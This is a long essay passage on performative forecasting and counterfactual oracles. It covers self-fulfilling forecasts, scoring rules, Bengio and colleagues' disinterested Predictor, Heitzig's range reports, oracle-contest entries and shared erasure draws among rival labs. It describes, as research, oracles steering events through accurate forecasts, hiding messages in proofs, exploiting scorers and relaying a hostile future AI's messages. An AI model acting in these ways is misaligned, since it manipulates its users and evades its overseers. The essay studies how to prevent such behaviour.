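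*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster does not need continuity if it can choose among several forecasts at random. Suppose the ministry's oracle announces 7.25 per cent with probability 0.627 and 7.26 per cent otherwise. The ministry builds nothing after the first forecast and builds the works after the second, so average unemployment equals the average forecast, 7.254 per cent. But each forecast is wrong by at least three-quarters of a percentage point, and the oracle's random draw decides whether the ministry builds.

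Perdomo's general result goes beyond this example to cover forecasts that must be right on average within many groups of cases. A forecaster can learn from experience to meet that standard, however people react to the forecasts. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ forecasts, which is slow for a ministry that publishes four a year. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can meet the standard and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so meeting it does not make a forecast useful.

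### A number that already contains the user's reaction

A user that responds smoothly does have a self-consistent forecast, but may learn little from it. Suppose inflation will be $B$ per cent if a central bank does nothing. The bank reads a forecast $o$ and, for every point by which it exceeds the 2 per cent target, tightens enough to take $c$ points off inflation. A self-consistent forecast then satisfies

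$$o = B - c\,(o-2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad o = \frac{B+2c}{1+c}.$$

| Response of the bank ($c$) | Forecast if $B = 4$ | Forecast if $B = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The more strongly the bank responds, the closer every forecast comes to the target, and the harder it is to tell a mild problem from a serious one. A counterfactual oracle's forecasts hide the same information when the default policy works well, but the bank can avoid this by choosing a fixed default instead. With a forecast that has to stay true once it is read, the bank would have to ignore the forecast to avoid this, which would make the forecast pointless.

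The bank also can't rank its options from this number alone. The forecast of 2.4 per cent assumes the 3.6 points of tightening that the bank will carry out after reading it, and gives no estimate for more or less tightening. If the bank knew how much tightening the forecast assumed, it could subtract that effect and add the effect of another policy, as it would with a baseline forecast. The bank can write down the default policy behind a baseline forecast before it asks, but it is consulting the oracle to decide what it will do after reading this one. And if the forecast reassures the bank, so that it tightens by less than the oracle expected, the forecast becomes false.

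Self-consistent forecasts suit a user who mainly needs to decide whether to publish. The regulator needs both the baseline of 20 per cent and the self-consistent 50 per cent to see what publication would do to the bank.

### Several true answers

The proofs of 1954 guarantee at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. In their example, publishing a probability $p$ makes the probability of a run

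$$R(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run would all be accurate once read. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them, yet the choice can make a run unlikely or nearly certain.

A proper scoring rule may not lead the AI to any of the true answers. The table shows the expected squared error for several forecasts, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

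| Published probability of a run | Probability after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This is slightly false, but it makes the run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict. In the earlier example, where the chance of failure was $0.2 + 0.6p$, the expected squared error is $0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p)$. This is largest at $p = 0.5$, the only self-consistent answer, so the AI would do better to announce that the bank is certain to survive or certain to fail.

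These examples reflect a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every proper scoring rule there are cases in which the only self-consistent answer does not get the best score. This can happen even when people's reactions dampen the effect of a forecast. If the reactions are smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, then apart from forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the squared-error rule often rewarded substantially inaccurate forecasts.

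For a yes-or-no question, a designer can choose a scoring rule whose best answer is as close to self-consistent as the user likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But the penalties for inaccuracy then have to differ enormously from one probability to another, so an AI trained this way might take much more care near two-thirds than near one-half. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

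Training can also reach self-consistent answers if the developer repeatedly adjusts the forecast to fit the outcomes of the previous one, without rewarding the AI for changing those outcomes. The network whose answer climbed from 6 to 10.5 when an engineer retrained it on published profits is an example. In the bank-run example, a forecast that starts at 55 per cent drifts down to 10, and one that starts at 65 drifts up to 90. The AI then has no motive to prefer a run, but the starting point of its training determines whether one happens, and a government would hardly accept deciding a bank's fate that way.

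### Separating the forecast from its release

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the choice to separate code that people can inspect. The paper develops the proposal for a goal-free Scientist AI, with requirements for such a system and a safety argument, but no complete design.

The forecaster, called the Predictor, learns from a fixed set of data. Before the system releases an answer, the surrounding code uses the Predictor to forecast what would happen if the system released one number or another. The Predictor has to treat each release as an intervention, as though someone had set the number from outside. Otherwise it might take a published 90 per cent as a sign that the bank was already in trouble. When treated as an intervention, the number can change the Predictor's forecast of what depositors will do next, but not its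 estimate of the bank's past condition.

An answer $q$ is self-consistent if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big),$$

where $y$ is the event, $x$ is the information in the question, $Q$ is the Predictor's probability and $\tilde Q(y \mid x)$ is the answer the system releases. This is the condition $p = R(p)$, with the Predictor's estimate of people's reactions in place of the reactions themselves.

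The developers never reward, rank or select a Predictor for what its answers bring about. If the regulator publishes a forecast and the bank fails, a later training run may include the failure as an ordinary historical record, but the current run can't use it as a reward. Bengio and colleagues want training to give the Predictor no reason to steer events through its forecasts, and a toy example in the paper shows how an AI could do so. A counter moves one step right or left at a time, and the chance of a step to the right is whatever the forecast announced, as long as that is between 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in this range is true. An AI could therefore steer the counter towards a target without ever making a false forecast, by announcing 75 per cent whenever the counter was to the left of the target and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right.

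If several answers are self-consistent, the surrounding code picks one by explicit criteria that auditors can check. It might choose the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would be 10 per cent in the bank-run example. If no answer is self-consistent, the code can release the one that comes closest.

The code can also withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too much. It measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the bank whose risk rises from 20 to 50 per cent on publication, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1 and the log-odds rise by 1.39, so a system with a limit of 1 would withhold the forecast. The paper assumes that silence is the cautious choice and says that other cases need separate analysis. One such case may be a regulator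 that publishes a forecast for every large bank, since depositors would notice a blank entry for one bank.

For a powerful institution, the harder problem is who writes the criteria. Suppose voters tend to support the expected winner, and a government's oracle finds two self-consistent forecasts of its chance of re-election, 40 and 60 per cent. If the government defines the harm to avoid as "political instability" and counts its own defeat as instability, the code will publish 60. The forecast will be accurate, so an auditor who checks only accuracy will find nothing wrong, even though the government has used it to improve its chances. The committee chairman who adjusted the budget baseline could expect opponents to quote the other estimate, but here nobody outside the government may know that the other forecast would also have been accurate.

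Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers the danger that training might produce a harmful Predictor, and explicitly excludes misuse by people. They have a good case that an AI without a stake in the outcome is safer than one that picks among true answers to raise its own score. But the institution then makes that choice instead. The audit protects the public only if the auditors are independent, see every self-consistent answer the code evaluated, and can reject the criteria before anyone asks the question.

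### Reporting a range

Heitzig proposes to remove the oracle's choice between answers that would stay accurate once they were read. The founder's question about how likely her start-up is to succeed has three such answers: 10, 80 and 90 per cent. The 80 is unstable. If the oracle announced slightly less and kept correcting itself, its answer would fall to 10, and if it announced slightly more, its answer would rise to 90. Whichever number it reports, the oracle influences her company's future, and it has no basis in her question for choosing between them.

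Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. If the founder reads "10 to 90 per cent", decides to believe the top half and acts on that, her resulting chance of success must still lie between 10 and 90 per cent. Each probability in the set must also be one that at least one of these readings would bring about. Several sets may pass both tests, and the oracle reports the smallest. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, even when a small change in the forecast would sharply change how people react.

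If the answer has to be a single interval, the oracle in the bank example starts with the baseline, 0.2. Announcing 0.2 would lead to 0.32, so it extends the interval to 0.32. Announcing 0.32 would lead to 0.392, so it extends the interval again. These steps approach 0.5, so the final interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Heitzig proves that the interval always runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that the steps approach if three conditions hold: reactions are continuous, a higher announcement never makes the event less likely, and announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual values would lead to.

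The founder's baseline is 40 per cent, below the tipping point of 80. Under those conditions her interval would be 10 to 40 per cent, which leaves out both optimistic answers. Heitzig also works through a version in which a wide range unsettles her, so the condition on ranges fails. In that version, if the set does not have to be a single interval, the smallest one contains everything from 10 to about 26 per cent and a few scattered values up to 40. A more inclusive rule, which requires the set to contain every self-consistent answer, gives 10 to 90 per cent. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so somebody still has to choose one, though they can do so before they know the question.

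A powerful user also keeps some control through its default policy, which largely determines the baseline. With a baseline of 79 per cent, the founder's interval would be 10 to 79, but with a baseline of 81 it would be 81 to 90. A government could move a bank's interval in the same way by promising in advance to guarantee deposits. This seems less troubling than picking a convenient forecast, because the government would have to adopt a real policy that others can see and criticise.

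The condition that a higher announcement never makes the event less likely is a more serious obstacle. It holds for bank runs and start-ups, but a lab or a ministry usually consults an oracle to prevent what it forecasts. Suppose a serious cyberattack has an 80 per cent chance if nobody reads the forecast, and a lab that reads $p$ adds safeguards that bring the chance down to $0.8 - 0.6p$. The self-consistent answer is again 50 per cent. But announcing 80 per cent would bring the chance down to 32 per cent, so the interval has to run from 32 to 80 per cent, well beyond the self-consistent answer on both sides. For the ministry that builds only if the forecast is above 7.25 per cent, the interval is 6 to 8 per cent unemployment, which is correct but doesn't tell the ministry that building leads to 6 per cent and doing nothing leads to 8.

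An interval can still settle some decisions. Say a deposit insurer wants extra staff to handle claims if the bank's chance of failure is above some threshold. An interval of 20 to 50 per cent is enough to decide if the threshold is 10 or 60 per cent, but not if it is 30 per cent.

Even an interval that the oracle reports honestly may be wrong, because the oracle has to estimate how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and in the design by Bengio and colleagues, the code that chooses among answers relies on the same kind of estimate. A government that publishes one forecast about a bank never learns what would have happened if it had published a different one.

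For possible harms, Heitzig suggests comparing the top of the range with the user's limit, which builds in some caution. The lab with an interval of 32 to 80 per cent would then act on 80 per cent, the same baseline forecast that a counterfactual oracle would have given it.

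## Choosing questions that the user's power does not spoil

If a frontier lab asks how many cyberattacks will follow its next release, the answer will depend heavily on the lab's own decisions, which makes the question hard. The lab could ask easier questions, whose answers depend less on what it does. The next table sorts questions by how much control a lab or a government has over the answer, from none in the first row to nearly complete in the last.

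| Kind of question | Example | What mainly settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts already settled but unknown | How long did each mouse in an old cancer trial live? | The past |
| Natural events | Will a major earthquake strike this region within a year? | Geology |
| Short-range social outcomes | How many people will die of Covid-19 next week? | Infections that have already happened |
| Long-range social outcomes | What will unemployment be in a year? | The economy and the government's response to it |
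| The user's own plans | When will the lab release its next model? | The lab |

Even a powerful institution can rely on a forecast about mice or earthquakes as given, but not on one about unemployment or its own release dates.

### Settled facts and natural events

James Miller's entry in *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 competition, uses an example in which researchers gave 100 mice with cancer various treatments five years ago and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle has to write a program that estimates a mouse's lifespan from a plain description of the animal, its cancer and its treatment. After an erasure, an automatic checker runs the program on the recorded cases. It rewards accuracy, and also shortness so that the oracle can't submit a copy of itself. Readers of the answer can't change how long those mice lived, and the checker doesn't have to wait for an outcome.

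Some questions seem to be about settled facts, but how their answers are scored still depends on what the user does. Suppose a lab asks whether anyone has stolen its newest model. The automatic scorer can't check whether a theft happened, only whether the lab's security team has confirmed one by December. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a theft took place, and routine checks find one theft in ten, the oracle does best by answering 3 per cent. A manager who takes this as the chance of a theft will be wrong by a factor of ten. To get a useful answer, the lab would have to investigate thoroughly after every erasure.

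No government can stop a major earthquake, but it can reduce deaths through building rules and evacuations. It should therefore ask the oracle about the earthquake and work out the likely deaths itself. Wei Dai, another entrant, points out that an oracle has no reason to predict a disaster that would destroy the system that scores it. Suppose a major earthquake has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and half of such earthquakes would destroy the scorer. The oracle's answer affects its score only in the 95 per cent of cases in which the scorer survives. An earthquake happens in 5 of those 95, so the oracle forecasts about 5.3 per cent instead of 10. The government can prevent this by keeping the scorer where the earthquake would not reach it.

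### How far ahead a government can look

The more slowly a user's actions take effect, the longer a forecast of a social outcome stays free of the user's influence. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from thirteen teams over ten weeks in autumn 2020, when both governments were tightening restrictions. The teams predicted weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The researchers concentrated on the first two weeks because restrictions that nobody yet knew about would make less difference in that time.

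The table gives the average error for Germany. The combined forecast is the median of the teams' forecasts, and the naive forecast repeats last week's number.

| Average error, Germany | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, combined forecast | 11,534 | 37,620 |
| Cases, naive forecast | 18,475 | 32,690 |
| Deaths, combined forecast | 200 | 334 |
| Deaths, naive forecast | 479 | 835 |

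The combined forecast of cases was clearly better than the naive one a week ahead but somewhat worse two weeks ahead. This was partly luck, because German cases stayed level for about half the period. Many models also predicted too many cases in early November, probably because a partial lockdown and new testing rules had slowed the rise in reported cases. Deaths remained predictable for longer, and several models beat the naive forecast three or four weeks ahead. Deaths follow infections after a delay, so a new restriction takes longer to affect them. They also rose fairly steadily in Germany, which made the naive forecast easy to beat.

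The same reasoning gives other institutions very different ranges. Interest rates act slowly on inflation, so a central bank can take a forecast of next month's inflation almost at face value. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can cut off users within hours, so it can influence that model's misuse at almost any range. If the lab has let anyone download the model, it can't take it back, so it has less power over misuse and a baseline forecast of misuse is easier to use.

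The drawback is that a user who can't affect an outcome in time can only prepare for it, as with the umbrella. Bracher and colleagues mention allocating resources and planning vaccine trials. A health ministry that expects more deaths next week can also move staff between hospitals, but it can't use next week's figure to decide whether a lockdown is worthwhile, since most of the benefit would come later.

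A powerful user can sometimes replace a question about an outcome with one about the conditions behind it. A lab could ask how many of 1,000 widely used programs contain a flaw that its new model can find, instead of how many attacks will follow the model's release. Once the lab has trained the model and fixed the list of programs and the test, the release date doesn't affect the answer. After an erasure, the lab can run the test. The answer doesn't cover what criminals would do, but it helps the lab choose among release dates without first assuming one.

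### Asking what people would have produced

A lab hardly needs an oracle to find out its own plans, but it can ask what a planned piece of work would produce. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong judged that the best questions for a counterfactual oracle ask "what humans would have achieved had they done the work". Wei Dai won the contest's $350 prize for questions of this kind.

In one of Wei Dai's entries, the user asks for the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits until the period is over, collects the highest-voted posts, and scores the oracle's text by how similar it is to them. If there is no erasure, researchers can read the predicted posts at once and build on them. Wei Dai thought this could greatly speed up safety research at little risk, because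 the oracle would produce texts much like those people would have written anyway.

In another of Wei Dai's entries, the user asks the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then does it. The committee can recommend more questions. For example, it might recommend asking the oracle to forecast the results of several actions, and then asking what the committee would recommend if it knew those forecasts. When an answer is erased, the real committee reads the earlier forecasts and decides. Wei Dai called the entry "Superintelligent Agents", and the name fits, because a government that automatically carries out each predicted recommendation no longer has a system that only answers questions.

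The predicted posts come from a world that never happens if anyone reads them. But a valid proof in those posts, unlike an unemployment forecast, stays valid whoever wrote it and whatever the reader does next. The same is largely true of software and safeguard designs. Users can test these before relying on them, without knowing their own default policy or the size of their own effect. A valid proof is still useful even if the prediction was inaccurate and the researchers would never have found it.

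For mathematics, the user may not need to commission any human work. One entrant suggested asking for a proof in a format that a program such as Lean can check, so that the program can give the reward after an erasure. Armstrong, replying to a similar idea, said that a valid proof can still hide a message in unnecessary steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to get useful work from AI systems that only predict, adds that people don't know how to formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI. For questions whose answers can't be checked this way, the automatic scorer needs real human work to compare with the answer.

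### What the promise costs

Powerful users have an advantage here because they can promise more work. Suppose a lab asks what 400 researchers would discover about a safety problem in a year, and commits to spending $100 million on the project if an erasure hides the answer. If the chance of erasure is 1 per cent, the expected cost is $1 million per question. The other 99 per cent of the time, the lab reads the predicted results straight away and doesn't need to run the project. Someone working alone might only be able to promise a month of their own time, and would learn what one person could work out in a month.

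The lab doesn't waste the $100 million if an erasure happens, because it still gets the research, but a year later. It needs to have the money available, though. If it asks 50 such questions a year, it has a 39 per cent chance of at least one erasure and a 9 per cent chance of two or more. Contest participants suggested "erasure insurance". An insurer would charge the lab a little over $1 million per question and pay for the project after an erasure.

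The expected cost per question leaves out the cost of training. Each erased project gives the oracle one scored answer to learn from, so 1,000 scored answers would cost $100 billion, however rare erasures are. The lab would so have to train the oracle mostly on small tasks and work that people have already done. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests training on texts in order of date, so that the model always predicts later texts from earlier ones. This is cheap, but it gives the model either very few examples or only examples of predicting a short way ahead. The lab would have to hope that the oracle's skill carried over to a year-long project with 400 people.

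### Why the oracle has to believe it

An oracle scored after erasures forecasts what the lab will actually do after an erasure, even if the lab has promised something else. If the oracle predicts that the lab's board will cancel the project and have one employee write a two-page summary instead, its best answer is that summary. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

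The board would have good reasons to cancel. By then it may have other uses for the $100 million, and the 400 specialists may be busy with something else. It will also know that a prediction of the project's results is in sealed storage, and that opening it would save nearly all the money. If the oracle predicts that the board will open it, its answer can influence people before the system scores it, and erasure no longer protects against this.

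The lab can make its promise more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee before asking the oracle, signing contracts with the researchers, and storing the answer where none of its staff can read it. A record of carrying out smaller projects after earlier erasures would also help. This may be harder for a government than for a company, because a later parliament can usually take the money back.

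### Similar is not the same as useful

The scorer rewards the oracle for resembling human work, even when the answer is wrong. A predicted proof with one false line might score almost full marks but be invalid. If the researchers are equally likely to choose either of two designs, the text with the best expected score may be a mixture of both that doesn't work. The lab's own checks should catch such failures, but only after it has spent resources on a useless answer. A machine-learning model that measures similarity may also have weaknesses that the oracle can exploit, in which case Wei Dai would use a simpler measure.

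An oracle that imitates people perfectly also does no better than they would. The entrant evhub tried to overcome this limit by having a person answer each question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, which the oracle would answer in the same way. Wei Dai objected that if every answer were erased, people would have to work through the whole tree of questions themselves. If each question leads to ten others, the sixth level down has a million questions, which would cost $1 billion to answer at $1,000 each. The next level would cost $10 billion. Even a government would soon run out of money, and the oracle would then predict the unfinished work.

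*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raises a different worry, that an oracle that can only approximate human behaviour might predict someone who thinks like a person but has different values. The difference in values would be easier to overlook in a committee's advice than in a proof.

Advice also depends more on circumstances. Suppose a predicted committee, writing in June, recommends that the lab delay its model because a rival has just had an accident. If the lab reads this in January, it could warn the rival and prevent the accident, which would remove the reason for the delay. The lab should therefore have the committee state its reasons and which events would change its mind. The lab can then examine the argument instead of simply following the advice.

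Some work is valuable only because people actually did it. One entrant proposed asking how a citizens' assembly would vote on a law after months of discussion, citing the 99 Irish citizens who considered abortion law from 2016. A government might learn from the answer what informed citizens would think. But a predicted vote gives a law none of the legitimacy that a real vote would, and the entrant thought the question better suited to testing an AI than to making laws.

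### When the researchers use AI

In 2026, a research team with $100 million would normally use AI for much of its work, so a prediction of what the team would write is partly a prediction of what AI systems would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this dangerous because those systems may be unsafe. The problem gets worse if the user asks for exceptional work, since that can make an AI author more likely. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

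Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans will solve some problem within a month, and a 1 in 100 chance that a powerful AI already exists in secret and will publish a solution. If a user asks it to continue a text that solves the problem this month, it will assign an AI author ten times the probability of a human one. A lab can avoid much of this risk by asking what a named team would write, whether or not the team succeeds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also discusses asking for no more than people would probably produce, which is safer but gives up much of what a very capable AI could offer.

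The lab could promise that the team would work without AI, but the work would then be slower, and the team would still read papers that others had written with AI. At the least, the lab should keep the team from using a copy of the oracle. A model that predicts its own output can make almost any answer correct, because whatever it writes is a good prediction of what it would write.

A hostile future AI could also shape the text that the oracle predicts so that people who read it today help create that AI. Armstrong gave the entrant cousin_it $150 for showing how such messages could pass back through a chain of oracles. Both suggest predicting only a short way ahead, as cousin_it explains in *Contest*.

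A powerful user can partly make up for a short range by hiring more people. The $100 million that would pay 400 researchers for a year would pay 4,800 for a month. This doesn't speed up research in which each step depends on the one before. For that research, the lab could instead read a prediction of the first month's work, ask what the team would add in the second month, and so on. It would have an 89 per cent chance of getting through twelve months without an erasure. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns against feeding predictions back into the model like this. A year of research that appears overnight is more likely to come from a powerful AI than from people, and the model may continue it as such an AI would. A lab that keeps to short ranges is therefore better off asking for work that many people can do side by side.

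## When rival labs and governments consult oracles at once

An erasure hides an answer from the institution that asked for it, but rivals can still read the answers from their own oracles. If ten governments each ask whether a large bank will fail, and an erasure hides the answer from one of them, the other nine still act on their forecasts. The oracle whose answer was erased therefore has to predict a world that the other oracles have influenced.

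### Two labs ask about chip prices

Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle makes its forecast as though nobody will see it, but takes into account that people will see the forecast from DeepMind's oracle. If that forecast is high, DeepMind may buy chips early and push the price up, so OpenAI's oracle raises its own forecast. DeepMind's oracle adjusts to OpenAI's forecast in the same way. The forecasts stop changing only when neither oracle can improve its answer by reacting to the other's.

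Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the oracles can settle only on self-consistent forecasts. They argue that hiding one oracle's answer hardly changes the oracles' combined effect. Because of this, an oracle scored only when its own answer is hidden behaves like one scored when everybody reads its answer. How similar they are depends on the number of oracles and on how people treat a missing answer.

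### Two, ten and very many users

Take the bank whose chance of failure is $0.2 + 0.6p$ when a regulator publishes the forecast $p$. Suppose that $n$ governments now publish forecasts $o_1,\dots,o_n$ and that depositors respond to the average. A missing forecast counts as zero, because it gives no warning. The chance of failure is then

$$P = 0.2 + 0.6\,\frac{o_1 + \dots + o_n}{n}.$$

If each government has its own rare erasures, people will almost certainly read the other $n-1$ forecasts when an erasure hides forecast $i$. Oracle $i$ therefore does best by reporting

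$$o_i = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{n}\sum_{j\neq i} o_j.$$

The oracles all face the same problem and give the same answer $o$, so

$$o = 0.2 + 0.6\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,o, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad o = \frac{n}{2n+3}.$$

If a single random draw hides all the forecasts together, every term in the sum is zero and each oracle reports 0.2.

| Number of governments | Forecast with separate draws | Chance of failure after everyone reads it | Forecast with one shared draw | Chance of failure after everyone reads it |
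|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 37.1% | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 43.5% | 46.1% | 20% | 32% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | 20% | 32% |

With very many users, each counterfactual oracle gives the same answer as one ordinary self-consistent oracle. This happens even when everyone follows the rules and each forecast is exact for the world in which that oracle's answer is erased. The erasures no longer keep the oracles' influence out of the forecasts, and the bank is more likely to fail than it would be if one shared draw decided all the erasures.

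Hudson and Treutlein's conclusion is too strong for two governments in this example, since the oracles settle on 28.6 per cent and the chance of failure after publication is 37.1 per cent. It is nearly right for ten governments, and exactly right even for two if depositors ignore a missing forecast and average the rest. When one forecast is hidden, they then give the other full weight, so $o = 0.2 + 0.6\,o$ and both oracles report 50 per cent.

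Hudson and Treutlein also consider groups in which each oracle assumes that it doesn't exist. In a group of $n$, each oracle predicts a world with $n-1$ oracles, each of which predicts a world with $n-2$, and so on. If depositors average the available forecasts, a lone oracle reports 20 per cent, two oracles each report 32, three each report 39.2 and ten each report 49.7. Adding oracles again moves the forecasts towards 50.

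### Forecasts that break a promise

Interaction between oracles can change whether an agreement holds, not only shift a number. Suppose two labs have promised each other to pause. Each would keep its promise without a forecast, but would break it if its oracle forecast that the other lab would break its own.

Both oracles may forecast that the labs will keep their promises, and they will be right. But they may also both forecast cheating, even though both labs would have kept their promises if neither had consulted an oracle. When an erasure hides the first lab's answer, that lab keeps its promise, but the second lab has read that the first will cheat, so it cheats. The first oracle forecast that the second lab would cheat, so it gets a perfect score. The second oracle gets a perfect score in the same way when an erasure hides its answer.

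Heitzig calls choosing among several self-consistent answers an act. Here no one makes that choice deliberately, because whether the oracles end up forecasting trust or cheating may depend on how their training began. With a shared draw, the oracles would forecast what the labs do when neither has read a forecast, which is to keep their promises.

There may also be no pair of forecasts that are both correct. Suppose two labs are each choosing whether to launch a model on Monday or Tuesday. The first lab wants to launch on a different day from its rival, while the rival wants to launch on the same day. The rival launches on whatever day its oracle names, so the first lab's oracle has to name that day too to be correct. The first lab then picks the other day, which makes the rival's oracle wrong. A shared draw also solves this problem, because each oracle then only has to forecast the day the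 other lab would choose by default.

Another danger arises if both institutions use copies of one model. Hudson and Treutlein warn that an oracle might treat its copies' answers as changing along with its own. In the example with two governments, if both oracles report $q$, the chance of failure when one report is hidden is $0.2 + 0.3q$, and the expected squared error is $0.2 - 0.1q + 0.4q^2$. This error is lowest at $q = 0.125$, so both copies would report 12.5 per cent, although the true chance of failure when one report is hidden would be about 24 per cent. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will instead produce oracles that treat other oracles' answers as fixed, but both kinds behave identically on the training examples the two researchers consider.

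### One draw for everyone

Hudson and Treutlein think that avoiding such interactions requires forecasts of a world where oracles cannot exist. A possible alternative is a shared draw, which leaves the oracles in the world but hides all their answers at once. Separate draws almost never hide every answer together. If each user's answer has a 1 per cent chance of being erased, two users both lose their answers once in 10,000 times, and ten users all lose theirs once in 10^20 times.

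Rivals who don't trust each other could still make a fair draw. After the oracles have locked in their answers, each party seals a number from 0 to 99. The parties then open their numbers together and add them up. If the total ends in 00, an erasure happens. As long as one party picks its number at random and keeps it secret, nobody can predict or steer the result. A party that dislikes the total could refuse to open its number, so the rules would need a penalty for refusing. Everyone would also have to ask at the same time, which is awkward for a government during a crisis.

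The parties would then have to agree on which questions the draw covers. Hiding forecasts of chip prices achieves little if a rival can still read a forecast of chip production. But a lab that tells its competitors what it wants to ask may reveal what it plans to buy. A single monthly draw for all questions would avoid the need to share them, but it would leave every participant without answers about once every eight years.

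Secrecy is the hardest requirement to meet, because a forecast helps a government most when its rivals have none. If the oracles predict that participants will look at hidden answers, their forecasts move back towards those from separate draws. With ten governments, each oracle reports 27 per cent instead of 20 if it predicts that each of the other governments will look half the time.

Verification is difficult because a party can read a stored answer or rerun its oracle without outsiders noticing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a similar point about agreements to slow AI development. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not tests underground. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering questions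 about recipes. It would be just as hard to tell that a data centre was repeating a forbidden forecast.

Some of the benefit remains if a few institutions stay out. If nine of ten equally influential governments join the shared draw, their oracles report 22 per cent and the tenth government's oracle reports 32 per cent. But if the tenth government has half of the total influence, the other nine oracles report 28.6 per cent, the same as with two governments using separate draws. A scheme without the United States or China might therefore achieve little on questions that those countries largely decide.

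Having everyone consult one oracle would be simpler, since a single erasure would hide its answer from all of them. But they would have to trust whoever ran it, and rival powers would be unlikely to send their military questions to the same machine. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in the machine's planning world. A lab could extend this design on its own by specifying a planning world where every oracle's screen is blank. This would need no cooperation, but the forecasts could never be checked against real events.

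A shared draw also makes the forecast less useful to a government, which learns only what would happen if nobody read a forecast. With separate draws, it learns what will happen if it ignores its own forecast while its rivals read theirs, which is the situation it will face if it keeps to its default. In the example with two governments, the oracle reports a 20 per cent chance of failure, but the chance is 26 per cent if one government ignores the forecast and the other publishes it. Each user therefore has to correct for its rivals' reactions as well as its own actions.

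### Existing agreements

No public arrangement between labs or governments provides for shared erasure or any other joint handling of forecasts, but several recent arrangements contain parts that such a scheme could use.

The closest thing to an organiser is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body modelled on the self-regulator of American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. It could in principle also run a draw among its members, but the labs have not said what enforcement powers it would have, and it would not bind governments.

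The most promising idea for verification comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who proposed giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops inside each frontier lab (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has said it will follow. These evaluators could check that sealed forecasts stay sealed, though nobody has proposed giving them this task.

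The White House Accord of September 2026, which six American companies signed, is less suitable. It requires each company to hire an external auditor, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. An auditor who sees only one company's records can't confirm that its rivals left their forecasts unread.

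Agreements between states are even weaker. In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which includes early warnings and common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from their talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A promise not to read a secret forecast would be at least as hard to monitor.

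Competition law may also be an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions protect companies only partly. Labs that jointly decided which chip-price forecasts to hide from themselves would probably want legal advice too.

### When rivals respond to the action

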